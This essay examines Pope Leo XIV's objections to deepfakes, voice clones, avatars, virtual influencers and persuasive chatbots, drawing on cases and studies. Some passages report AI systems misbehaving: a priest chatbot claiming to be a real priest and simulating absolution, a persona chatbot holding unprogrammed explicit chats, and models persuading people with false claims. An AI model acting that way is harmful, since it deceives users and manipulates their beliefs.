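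Taken literally, Mendonça's claim is too strong for a single fake. One forged speech does not change how people meet, just as one ungrammatical sentence does not change English. A grammar changes when enough people depart from it for long enough. In the study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners doubted genuine voices more often after hearing them mixed with convincing clones, which may have been an early sign of such a change. But that harm falls on everyone who relies on voices, so it does not explain how the forger wronged Leo in particular.

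The metaphor works better for individual victims if it includes the difference between speaking to someone as "you" and speaking about her as "she". The women on X had posted photographs that other people could reply to. Users gave a machine, Grok, instructions about a woman underneath her own picture, where she could read them, instead of speaking to her. They treated her as a thing to be discussed. Mendonça did not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows naturally from his idea, and it explains a wrong that involves neither false words nor deception.

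This argument does not depend on belief in God. An atheist can agree that people should be addressed as persons and that a voice ought to belong to whoever is speaking. In most of the cases, she does not need Mendonça's argument to see the wrong, because lying about what someone said, tricking old people and degrading women are wrong on any ordinary view of morality.

Theology adds more when the person copied has no wishes to violate. De Ruiter asks whether the person depicted would object, but a newborn baby has no opinion about how she appears, and a man with advanced dementia may no longer have one. For Leo, a deepfake can still wrong them because God made and loves them. A secular reader who believes in equal human dignity can also conclude that they are wronged, but not that the forger has insulted God.

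Christian teaching also removes Öhman's dilemma. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus says that a man who looks at a woman with lust has already committed adultery with her in his heart. A Christian who accepts this does not have to explain why the private video is wrong but the private fantasy is innocent, because he thinks the fantasy is wrong too. Most secular readers will find that too strict, and it does not explain why the video seems so much worse than the fantasy.

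### Impressionists, satirists and painters

If it is usurpation to borrow someone's face or voice and have them do what they never did, then many comedians, novelists and painters are usurpers too. Comedians imitate politicians' voices without permission and make them say ridiculous things. Novelists invent conversations for historical figures. In the 1950s Francis Bacon painted a series of popes based on Velázquez's portrait of Innocent X, and several of them are screaming.

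The best reply is that in these cases the audience can tell the imitation from the person. Someone listening to an impressionist hears both the comedian and the minister, and much of the pleasure comes from the difference between them. If the joke is cruel, the audience can blame the comedian. Visitors to a gallery know that Bacon's screaming pope is the painter's idea, not a record of something Innocent X did. Both the impression and the painting keep John of Damascus's "certain difference" between an image and its original, which a deepfake is designed to remove.

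Some jokes nevertheless use realistic fakes. In 2015 the American television host Ellen DeGeneres showed her audience a doctored video in which Pope Francis pulls a cloth from under the candles on an altar without knocking them over. The video does not seem to have wronged anyone. The picture of Francis in a white puffer coat, which went viral in 2023, fooled many people but did not make him look bad. De Ruiter's questions lead to sensible answers in both cases, since Francis would have had little reason to object to either fake.

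Jokes also spread without their context. In October 2026 a self-described satire account on X joked that Vice President JD Vance was going to visit Leo after his operation. So many readers missed the joke, or might have, that Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) refuted it. A realistic picture can spread without the name of the account that posted it even more easily than a written joke like this one, so a satirist who uses one has more reason to make the joke obvious in the picture itself. The word "fiction" in the small print under the Traoré video achieves little because viewers are unlikely to see it.

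One way to recognise satire is to ask whether it would still work if everyone knew it was invented. An impression would, and so would Bacon's paintings, but the channel for elderly Catholics would lose its audience. The pictures Grok produced also worked when everyone knew they were invented, so a work can pass this test and still seriously wrong the person it shows.

In 1983 the American pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom of the page not to take it seriously. A jury found that nobody could reasonably have believed the interview, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award because it feared that juries would otherwise punish political cartoonists for being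 offensive. *Hustler* deceived nobody, but it did two of the things that make deepfakes objectionable, since it put false words in Falwell's mouth and humiliated him sexually.

The Court decided what the law should tolerate, so one can accept its decision and still think *Hustler* wronged Falwell. He was also a powerful public moralist, and the parody mocked the authority he claimed, whereas the women on X had merely posted photographs. A realistic video of the scene would have gone further than the printed parody, because readers had to imagine Falwell, while viewers would have seen what looked like his body.

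Realism makes such a wrong worse but isn't essential to it. If a schoolboy passed round a pencil drawing of a classmate naked, she would be right to be angry, although nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Copying a face is therefore too broad a description of what is wrong with a deepfake. Leo's "usurping" is most accurate for copies that speak or act in someone's place, like the fake pope who answered Traoré's letter. People who make such a drawing, or pictures like those from Grok, by contrast, treat a girl or a woman as material for other people's entertainment, and would do so even if every viewer knew who had made the images.

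## Is a copy wrong when the person has agreed to it?

Leo XIV may have reason to object to some copies even when their subjects agreed to them. An authorised copy doesn't usurp anything, so consent would solve the problem if usurpation were all that was wrong. Leo partly suggests this when he complains that deepfakes violate people's privacy "without their consent". But he also calls faces and voices sacred, and people may not do whatever they like with a sacred thing, even one in their care.

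Soon after Leo's election, someone asked him to authorise an artificial pope on a website where anybody could log in for a "personal audience" and get answers to their questions. He refused. In July 2025 he told Elise Ann Allen that the pope was "high on the list" of people who should not have an avatar, a digital figure that stands in for a person, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025).

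The phrase implies that other people are on the list too. Some reasons for refusing depend on his office. A Catholic who asked the avatar whether she could remarry in church might act on an answer that no pope had given. But the reasons Leo gave Allen are more general. He worried about "a fake world" in which people wonder what is true, and he said that human life makes sense because people meet and form relationships. heise online's *Leo XIV does not want to become an AI pope* also quotes him as saying that people can find signs of God's presence in human relationships but will find it very difficult to discover God in AI. These reasons would apply just as much to a father who had a copy of himself call his daughter every night.

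Popes already let other people speak for them. In 2005, when John Paul II had lost most of his voice to illness, Archbishop Leonardo Sandri read the pope's texts aloud in St Peter's Square, where everyone could see that Sandri was speaking for him. The avatar would instead have used Leo's face and voice to deliver words that were not his. Leo could have agreed to the website but not to its answers, because software would have composed them during the conversation.

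In 2023, the American influencer Caryn Marjorie offered her followers a voice chatbot of herself for a dollar a minute. She had agreed to the copy, and customers knew they were talking to software, but the chatbot's words were still not hers. It soon held sexually explicit conversations with some customers, which she said nobody had programmed it to do.

Leo XIV comes close to this point in a passage about creative work, where he warns that surrendering our imagination and mental capacities to machines would mean "hiding our faces and silencing our voices". An authorised avatar of the pope could do this even while showing his face to millions of people, because he himself would be saying nothing.

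### Voices for people who are losing their own

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and many people who have it gradually lose their speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of the disease. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into the most likely words, which appear on a screen. At the end of a sentence, he can have it read aloud in a synthetic voice, which the researchers trained to match the voice he had before the illness.

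He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. People practised at understanding his remaining speech had understood about seven words a minute. He also kept a full-time job. By his own strict ratings, 53% of the sentences were right at once, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. The equipment is too bulky to leave the house, and the study followed only one person, so it doesn't show how well others would do.

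A text-to-speech program simulates the sound of his voice from the words on the screen. But he decides when to speak and to whom, he means what he says, and a friend who hears it can answer him. The illness had almost taken these things away, so the system arguably restores his speech. It can also decode his words wrongly, as when it had him asking for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll". If the synthetic voice read that aloud, he would seem to say something he never meant, much like the victim of a deepfake, except that he would be in the room to correct it.

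Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director with a slowly progressing form of motor neurone disease, has tried two copies of his voice, which *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) describes. The first was trained on phrases he recorded after nearly a decade of decline. It reproduced his slow, blurred speech, and listening to it deepened his sense of loss. The second used a short recording from before the illness. He writes, "I rarely think of it as synthetic", though he still has to type everything first and misses some of the emotional nuance of natural speech.

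The first copy resembled Barry's present voice more closely, yet he felt that the second was his. Resemblance alone therefore can't explain why a voice belongs to someone. Jamie Preece, who has cerebral palsy, is an even clearer example because he has no earlier voice to copy. In Preece, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), *Making my voice and owning its future*, he describes speaking through a stock voice called "Graham", which many of his friends also use. Sharing it makes it feel less his own, and at meetings somebody else with the same voice can get the credit for his ideas. Still, after twelve years he would not change it, writing that "to me, it is now my voice". He rejected a newer voice with a Yorkshire accent because the accent was from the wrong part of Yorkshire.

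For 36 years Preece relied on other people to interpret his speech and gestures, and they often changed his words. If he swore about a man, his interpreter might report only that Preece didn't like him. He has built several pages of swear words on the device, and its artificial voice lets him express himself more exactly than a human interpreter did.

Resemblance matters more to the people who listen. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, cloned the voices of 26 patients in Bengaluru who were about to lose part or all of the tongue to cancer surgery. Each clone needed less than 90 seconds of recorded speech. Afterwards, both patients and relatives gave the clones some of their highest marks, around 4.5 out of 5, for identity and ownership. The researchers had not validated their questionnaire or tested whether the clones helped anyone communicate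 after surgery.

One question was whether the listener would believe the voice was the patient's if they heard it on the telephone. A clone that scores high is useful to a man who wants to phone his wife, but equally useful to a swindler who gets hold of the file. The hospital seems to have understood this danger, since it made the clones offline and kept all recordings on its own systems. Leo's advice to protect one's voice also applies to these patients, although they must first let someone copy theirs.

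### A borrowed face as a disguise

An artificial face can protect a witness. In *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), the American director David France filmed people fleeing the persecution of gay men and women in Chechnya, a region of Russia. To keep their pursuers from recognising them, he replaced their faces with those of volunteers, many of them activists in New York. He tells viewers at the start that people in the film have been digitally disguised.

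Documentary makers used to blur such faces or film people in shadow, which hides their expressions as well as their features. The borrowed faces move as the witnesses' own faces moved, so viewers can still see a man flinch or smile at his boyfriend. Leo values the face because it reveals a person, and by that standard the borrowed faces are better than a blur, although the features are someone else's. During the film, one of the men, Maxim Lapunov, decides to accuse the authorities publicly, and as he does so the volunteer's face dissolves and his own appears.

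Both people agreed to the exchange, and the witness still says what he wants to say. Viewers have to trust the director, France, that the man behind the face exists and said these things, but they have to trust a director who blurs faces just as much. The volunteer also takes a risk, because someone who sees only a short clip might mistake him for the fugitive. A face that belongs to nobody would avoid that risk, so the volunteer's real face is hardly essential. The disguise is acceptable because the witness needs it and viewers know about it.

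### Copies of the dead

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing what she would say at Horcasitas's sentencing. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, she could not find the words when she sat down to write, but kept hearing what her brother would say. She wrote a script for him, and in May 2025 an AI likeness of Pelkey read it to the court. CBS News reported that the likeness told Horcasitas they could probably have been friends in another life, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives".

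Wales, speaking for herself, asked for the maximum sentence. Judge Todd Lang praised the video and said he had heard forgiveness in it that he thought was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecutors had requested. The Copper Courier reported that Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, filed a notice of appeal within hours. ABC15's *Defense attorney appeals after AI video used in court sentencing* quotes Lamm's objection to "reincarnating" Pelkey through AI.

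On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The appeals court disagreed. On 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the judge had relied on the video (Bontke, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*, 2026). The court considered the use of the video prejudicial, according to *Arizona manslaughter sentencing vacated due to use of AI 'victim impact statement'* (Krasean and Wong, 2026).

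The family had been honest about the video, and nobody in the courtroom thought that Pelkey was alive. The judge could still respond as if he had heard from Pelkey. Honest labelling prevents a false belief, but it may not stop a face and a voice from having their usual effect. If Wales had said, "I think Chris would have forgiven you," a listener would have weighed it as a sister's opinion and might have wondered how she knew. The video presented her opinion with Pelkey's face and voice, which made it look like his own testimony.

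The ruling was about fairness to Horcasitas, so it doesn't settle whether the video wronged Pelkey. He had never agreed to it. His sister probably knew him better than anyone else in the room, but only the injured person can forgive, so Wales couldn't do it for her brother even if she was right about his character.

Mourners face a similar problem in private. Some now talk to chatbots that imitate a dead relative's messages or voice. Unlike a photograph, the chatbot replies, but many will find talking to it just as harmless and perhaps more comforting. If a widow asks whether her husband would mind her marrying again, the software will answer in his voice, though he may never have considered the question. She may find the answer hard to ignore even if she knows where it came from.

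The dead man's permission would help only partly, since he could not have approved an answer that the software made up after his death. The Shoah Foundation at the University of Southern California avoids this problem with Holocaust survivors by filming them as they answer many questions. When a museum visitor asks a question, software finds the recorded answer that fits best. Visitors can seem to be talking with someone who has died, but they hear only what that person chose to say. The method is limited to questions the interviewers asked while the survivor was being filmed.

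### Preachers, priests and an artificial Christ

The American evangelist Billy Graham led his last crusade in 2005 and died in 2018. Joshua Pauling, a Lutheran vicar in North Carolina, writes in Mere Orthodoxy that a church member sent him a YouTube sermon in Graham's voice. The preacher mentioned a Vatican document from 2016 and urged listeners to leave comments. The video had more than half a million views within a few weeks, and the channel was full of similar sermons.

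Graham had not agreed to any of this, and many viewers were evidently deceived. Even if he had left written permission and the channel had labelled every video, the videos would still lack a preacher telling people what he himself believes and has found to be true. When software generates the words "I believe" in Graham's voice, nobody is vouching for what follows. Using a labelled clone to read out one of his own sermons that survives only as text would be much easier to defend.

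Pauling goes further, contrasting the fakes with a Jesus who walked at human speed and healed people with touch, mud and spittle. He thinks churches should answer deepfakes by gathering in person around preaching and the sacraments. This is a good reason to go to church, but as an objection to copies it is too broad, because it would count almost equally against the real Graham, who preached to millions through radio and television.

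In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a Californian organisation that explains and defends the faith, introduced "Father Justin", a chatbot with a beard and a clerical collar. It told some users that it was a real priest, and it simulated hearing confessions and absolving sins. After complaints, the organisation removed the collar and title within days and kept the character as Justin, a lay theologian. Consent was not an issue because the character did not copy a real person, but it had claimed an office that only the Church can confer. Clearer labels would have prevented the confusion, but the chatbot still would have had no power to absolve. The Vatican had already ruled out sacraments on the internet in 2002, so even an avatar of a real priest, made with his consent, could not have absolved anyone.

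Later that year, St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in its confessional as part of an art project called *Deus in Machina*. Visitors spoke to a face behind the screen that answered in their own languages. The organisers said they were not offering confession and warned people not to reveal personal information. About a thousand people took part, and roughly two thirds of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience.

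Nobody knows what Jesus looked like, so the face followed convention, as it does in an icon. John of Damascus would probably have defended a picture of Christ in that chapel. But someone who prays before an icon addresses Christ and doesn't expect the image to reply, whereas in Lucerne a language model replied in the first person as Christ. A visitor might have found its advice wise and consoling, as she might find a good novel, but a Christian could not take it as an answer to prayer merely because it came with Christ's face.

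### Do copies make people less scarce?

In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2024) discuss whether AI recreations of real people, which they call "digital duplicates", could make people less valuable, even when the copies are honest and the person has fully consented. Many philosophers think that a life is valuable partly because there is only one of it. If software can produce more of someone, each person might seem to be worth less, as a banknote loses value when the government prints too many.

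Danaher and Nyholm think the worry is plausible at first sight but only partly right. They distinguish instrumental scarcity, which concerns what a person can do for others, from intrinsic scarcity, which concerns the person as such. A popular professor can see only a few students a day, but a duplicate that answered questions in her style could help hundreds. Her help would then be less scarce, which could be good or bad depending on the situation. There would still be only one of her, and Danaher and Nyholm suggest that duplicates might even increase intrinsic scarcity. If the artificial pope had held ten thousand audiences a day, people might have valued an hour with Leo even more.

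Other philosophers doubt that the problem exists. In *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024), Lundgren argues that nothing supports the claim that duplicates make people less valuable. In *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness* (2024), Sweeney agrees that avatars can't make human beings less scarce, but thinks they can undermine the value of human uniqueness. Lange extends the discussion to groups, which also have limits on their size and cohesion. For example, a village choir that replaced its missing tenors with voice clones might sound better, but fewer villagers would be singing together.

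The banknote comparison fails because printing a banknote produces another banknote, while making an avatar of Leo produces only something that resembles him. Sweeney's concern still holds if it is about what people notice. A daughter who has grown used to her father's copy may stop caring whether he or the copy is calling, and he would lose something by that even though he is as irreplaceable as before.

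Danaher and Nyholm have also proposed conditions under which a duplicate is permissible:

- The person gives informed consent to its creation and to its continuing use.
- It does at least a little good.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- The situation does not require the real person's presence.

They think a duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions, but they don't think every duplicate must meet them all. The person should be able to try out the copy, veto it, and withdraw consent later. For the dead, they suggest a waiting period and mention the roughly seventy years that copyright often lasts after an author's death. They expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Danaher has declined to be duplicated, which Pondering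 AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher* connects with the difficulty of controlling a duplicate after its release.

The last condition matters most for Leo's avatar, since a clearly labelled website made with his consent might have met the others. Danaher and Nyholm's example is a man who is too busy to talk to his wife in the evenings and sends his duplicate. She wants him to listen to her, which the duplicate can't do for him. They concede that people disagree about when presence matters and that customs change. Some cultures think it respectful to pay strangers to mourn at a funeral. Their condition therefore leaves open whether a personal audience requires the person to be present, while Leo firmly believes that without the person it is not an encounter at all.

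### Who is speaking?

Consent does not separate the good copies from the bad ones very well. The more useful question is who decides what the copy says.

| Copy | Did the person agree? | Who chose the words? | Did the audience know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry's restored voice | Yes | Barry | Usually |
| Disguised witnesses in Chechnya | Yes | The witnesses | Yes |
| Marjorie's chatbot | Yes | Software | Yes |
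| Pelkey in court | No | His sister | Yes |
| Billy Graham's new sermons | No | Strangers or software | Often not |

Most of these cases fit the principle that a copy is acceptable when the person still speaks through it and nobody is misled. This explains why Barry can use a clone of his voice and why Leo could refuse an avatar without being inconsistent. It also fits Leo's message, in which he values faces and voices because they reveal someone.

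The principle is too strict for fiction and performance. An actor may license a clone of her voice to read a novel aloud, and she doesn't speak through it the way Barry does. But listeners don't take a novel's words as the narrator's own opinions even when she reads it herself, so the principle should apply only where people would naturally understand the words as coming from the person.

It is also vague about how much help a speaker can accept. Barry writes that by the time he begins a sentence, someone else has usually started speaking. A device that suggested whole replies would let him keep up, but he would be saying things he had merely approved. Politicians do this whenever they deliver a speechwriter's text, and they remain answerable for it. Approval is probably enough if he reads the words first and can reject them, but if he presses "yes" to everything because the conversation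 is moving fast, he has almost handed the approval over to the machine.

In other cases the principle is too lenient. A father could write a year of bedtime messages in one weekend, have a clone of his voice read them, and tell his daughter exactly what he had done. This may be the best thing he can give her if he is dying. But if he just wants his evenings free, he has still let her down, even though he wrote every word and hid nothing from her.

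Finally, a woman might write every line for a sexual avatar of herself and sell access to adults who know what they are buying. A liberal philosopher may see nothing wrong in that, apart from worries about money and pressure. Leo almost certainly would object, and he would need his claim that faces and voices are sacred, because she has consented and deceives nobody.

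## What is wrong with an artificial person who copies nobody?

A virtual influencer with an invented face copies nobody, so neither usurpation nor a lack of consent can explain what is wrong with her. If anyone is wronged, it must be the people who interact with her, or their friends and relatives, who lose time with them. Leo XIV therefore needs a second argument, which he gives in the section of his message headed "To be or to pretend to be".

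### Deception and substitution

Leo argues that bots and virtual influencers influence public debates and people's choices without being open about what they are. A chatbot, with its imitated feelings and constant affection, can take the place of other people in someone's life. It stores the user's thoughts and builds "a world of mirrors" around him, in which everything is made "in our image and likeness". Leo reverses this phrase from Genesis to describe people who surround themselves with images of their own minds. They miss the chance to meet others, "who are always different from ourselves", and to learn to live with them.

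Leo makes two charges, deception and substitution, and either can be true without the other. A bot that poses as a local mother in a town's Facebook group to argue against a new bypass deceives everyone who reads its posts, but it doesn't replace anyone's friends. A widower who talks every evening to what he knows is a program isn't deceived, but he may start doing so instead of going to choir practice. A label would expose the bot, but it wouldn't tell the widower anything he doesn't already know.

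Both charges apply partly to imitated feeling. If a chatbot has no feelings, "I missed you" is false even when the chatbot is labelled "AI". The widower can know it is false and still feel missed, much as the judge in Arizona knew that Christopher Pelkey was dead and still heard forgiveness in his artificial voice.

### How a virtual influencer works

Aitana López is an artificial model created by a small agency called The Clueless. The agency presents her as a pink-haired woman from Barcelona and posts pictures of her working out, travelling and wearing lingerie. Its founder, Rubén Cruz, says in *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month* (Llach, 2024) that clients kept cancelling projects, often because of problems with the human model or influencer. The agency made its own model so it would no longer depend on "other people who have egos, who have manias".

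Cruz's team designed her from market research. "We created her based on what society likes most," he said. Her pink hair and love of video games reflect a European fashion for East Asian culture. Designers produce the pictures with AI and Photoshop. The staff meet weekly to decide where she will go and what she will do, because they discovered in the first month that "people follow lives, not images". Blizine's *She has 400,000 Instagram followers and major brand deals. She’s also AI*, a repost of a *Fast Company* article from May 2026, adds that eleven people work on her and have given her a family, a cat, a star sign and a crush on the actor Jacob Elordi.

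Followers can pay to exchange messages with her on Fanvue, a subscription site similar to OnlyFans. Diana Núñez, the agency's other founder, says "we reply" when someone wants a photo, but not when men flirt. The agency collects the money, and in 2024 it put her average income at about €3,000 a month. By 2026 the figure for her whole business, including advertisements and a software product, was $50,000 to $80,000 a month. *Una influencer factura más de 4.000 euros al mes por fotos* (Duran San Juan, 2026) reports that the lingerie pictures alone bring in more than €4,000 a month. Since the agency also sells courses on building AI influencers, it has a reason to make the business sound profitable.

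The information followers get about her has changed. In April 2024 her Instagram profile described her as a "gamer at heart" and "fitness lover", according to the Taipei Times (2024). Cruz says that a Latin American actor with about five million followers once asked her out, not knowing that she did not exist. Her profile now includes the words "1st AI influencer", as Virtual Humans records, and Qué!'s *Influencers de IA Instagram* (2026) treats her as the clearest example of a label that Instagram introduced for AI profiles in September.

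Aitana is less of a machine than the label suggests. If staff write her messages, a subscriber who pays to chat with her is in touch with a human being, and is wrong only about who it is. That person speaks to him from behind a face that is not their own, as a Roman actor did with a *persona*. The label may even mislead him into thinking that nobody reads what he writes.

Cruz's reason for making her also illustrates Leo's charge of substitution better than anything her followers have done. Human models were late, vain or expensive, and they wanted things the agency did not. In these ways they differed from the people who hired them. The agency replaced them with a face that matches what its customers already like and has no wishes of its own.

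### What followers do when they know

Researchers have tested how audiences react when told that an influencer is artificial. The largest test, reported in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, was a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. The researchers varied how human the influencer looked and whether the advertisement disclosed that she was AI. More humanlike characters attracted more engagement. Disclosure reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video, especially when the character was very realistic. A further online experiment suggested that this happened because disclosure went against people's expectations and left them with negative feelings.

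But the effect reversed among people who already had experience with virtual influencers. In that group, highly realistic characters with a label drew more engagement than less humanlike ones. If the same holds elsewhere, labels may discourage engagement less as artificial people become familiar.

Clicks on an advertisement are a poor measure of attachment, since someone can ignore a swimsuit ad and still be fond of the woman in it. There is less evidence about attachment itself. DailyAI's *A Spanish agency created a profitable AI-generated model* (2023) reports Núñez's claim that many followers went on expressing their love for Aitana after the media revealed that she was artificial. Núñez has an interest in saying so, but an older case suggests the same thing. Followers of Lil Miquela, an American virtual influencer, were left guessing about what she was until 2018, when the company behind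 her came forward. Marketing Brew (2023) reports that she stayed popular and passed 2.5 million followers.

In two experiments with American women aged 18 to 34, *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) found that participants considered the influencer less credible when the disclosure was prominent than when it was subtle. An agency that has to disclose therefore has a commercial reason to make the disclosure subtle.

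*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026), an experiment with young adults, comes closest to separating the two charges. Some participants saw a disclosure, some had a short lesson about AI influencers, some had both and others had neither. The disclosure and the lesson each helped people recognise that the influencer was artificial, but recognising this did not stop them from comparing themselves with her or prevent the lower well-being associated with such comparisons. Although the study concerns envy rather than friendship, it shows that a harm can remain after a false belief is corrected.

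### Arguments from an unknown partner

Some artificial people are used to win votes or influence opinions rather than to attract customers. Lil Miquela has advocated for Black Lives Matter, according to Pursuit's *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (2026). "Emily Hart", a supporter of President Trump who posted bikini photos and political content, reportedly earned several thousand dollars a month before it emerged that a 22-year-old medical student in India had invented her.

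The quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If Hart gave a sound reason for lower taxes, it is still sound. But people in public debates also offer testimony. For example, someone might write that she is a nurse and has seen what the cuts have done. Each person also counts as one more citizen on their side. A bot that claims to be a nurse gives false testimony, and a thousand bots make an opinion look more popular than it is. This is the strongest part of Leo's complaint about "less-than-transparent" agents.

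He also says that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion". In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, each participant rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 15 minutes with a partner who wanted to change their mind, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

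The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, an AI was much better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

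The AI's advantage came from quantity. It replied almost instantly, with about 294 words at a time, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants found this slower AI more humanlike than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. So the models did not win these conversations by passing for people, although Leo's phrase about their "mimetic structure" might suggest that they would.

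He is also only partly right about "continuous optimization of personalized interaction". *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people, found that giving models information about the person they were talking to made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. Optimisation did more for open-source models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive at each turn, and using its choices raised the persuasiveness of these models by 2.3 points. Leading commercial models gained much less.

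Accuracy should worry Leo more. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, and 78% otherwise. In the newer experiments, participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

The participants were paid and had written conversations with strangers, so these findings may not apply to someone arguing with a trusted friend. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. The researchers concealed what the partner was but did not run a comparison in which participants were told, so the experiments do not measure what the concealment contributed. They mention earlier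 work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

If that is right, a label on a persuasive chatbot achieves less than it seems to. Learning that the writer is a machine does not help a reader find a false claim among the roughly 37 that an unconstrained AI made per conversation. It also does not reveal who is paying for the machine, which is more useful to know for most political messages.

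### Dennett's counterfeit people

The nearest secular counterpart to Leo's argument is that of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher and atheist. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called AI systems that pass for human beings "counterfeit people". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him as saying that they are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and could destroy human freedom. He wanted laws against both making them and passing them on.

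Dennett compared artificial people to counterfeit money. People accept banknotes because they assume the notes are genuine, so a forger harms even those who never handle his notes. Strangers online similarly assume that they are talking to real people. Someone who has argued with a bot for an hour may be ruder to the next stranger, even if that stranger is a real person with a sincere question. In a passage that Wadler (2023) quotes in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, Dennett also wrote that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people would help the powerful control attention by "exploiting our most irresistible fears and anxieties".

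The philosopher Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist. Its tone certainly is, and in the persuasion experiments a quarter of an hour with a very capable model had only a small effect ten months later. But Dennett's main point does not depend on a catastrophe, because trust among strangers can decline gradually, and each counterfeit person costs its maker almost nothing.

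Dennett bases his objection on the trust a society depends on, while Leo bases his on the encounter between one person and another. They therefore reach different conclusions about a companion chatbot that is labelled as one. A toy banknote marked "specimen" does not threaten anyone's trust in money, and by the same reasoning a chatbot that everyone knows is a chatbot is not counterfeit. Dennett's argument gives little reason to object to the widower's evening conversations. For Leo, those conversations are the harder case, because the widower could have spent the time with another person.

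In some cases, the abuse of trust explains what is wrong better than the loss of an encounter does. Thousands of people may read one comment by a bot in the Facebook group about the bypass. None of them would have befriended its supposed author, so the comment does not replace an encounter, but it does abuse every reader's trust. Like anyone else, Leo can condemn it as deceit without appealing to what a face or a voice is.

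On the other hand, Dennett takes for granted that the company of genuine people is worth more than a good imitation of it, much as forged money matters because genuine money is worth having. He argues that society needs to know which people are genuine, but this does not explain why their company is worth more. Leo's answer is that other people are different from us and that each of them is irreplaceable.

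### Novels, puppets and cartoon characters

People have long enjoyed the company of invented characters. Readers weep for Anna Karenina, and children tell secrets to glove puppets. If imitating a person were wrong in itself, novels and puppet shows would be wrong too, and few people think they are.

Novels and puppet shows are easy to clear of deception, since a novel has an author's name on the cover and an adult can see the puppeteer's arm. But an artificial person that looked artificial could still do harm. A talking cartoon bear could be just as affectionate as a chatbot with a human face, and just as available at two in the morning. Companies might even profit from making artificial people look artificial. MediaCat's *Influencer study* reports an experiment in which people liked cartoonish virtual influencers more than realistic ones. Humanlike characters did better in the field experiment,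 though, so the preference may depend on the product or on what people are used to.

The charge of substitution is harder to answer with novels, because people can also use them to avoid company. Don Quixote read so many romances that he lost his sense of reality. Eighteenth-century parents worried about what novels did to their daughters, and most worried too much. That history supports the view that Leo is repeating the parents' mistake.

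But Anna Karenina does not adapt to her reader. She makes choices he may find foolish, and she dies even if he wants her to live. To follow her for 800 pages, he has to take an interest in a woman who is unlike him and was invented by someone else unlike him. When a child talks to a puppet, the answers come from a puppeteer, who can be bored or surprised by what the child says. Good fiction therefore gives people practice in relating to others who are different from them, an ability Leo fears they will lose. A companion that adapts to give its users more of what they like offers much less of that practice.

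By this standard, Aitana's public posts are closer to a soap opera than to a chatbot. Writers decide each week what will happen to her, and 400,000 people see the same posts. Her paid messages are different, because they respond to one subscriber at a time and depend on him wanting to continue.

### Does a chatbot only reflect its user?

Leo's image of mirrors conflicts with his claim about persuasion, because a mirror shows people what they already are and doesn't change them. The experiments fit the claim about persuasion better, since chatbots told thousands of people that they were wrong about politics and persuaded almost half of the opponents.

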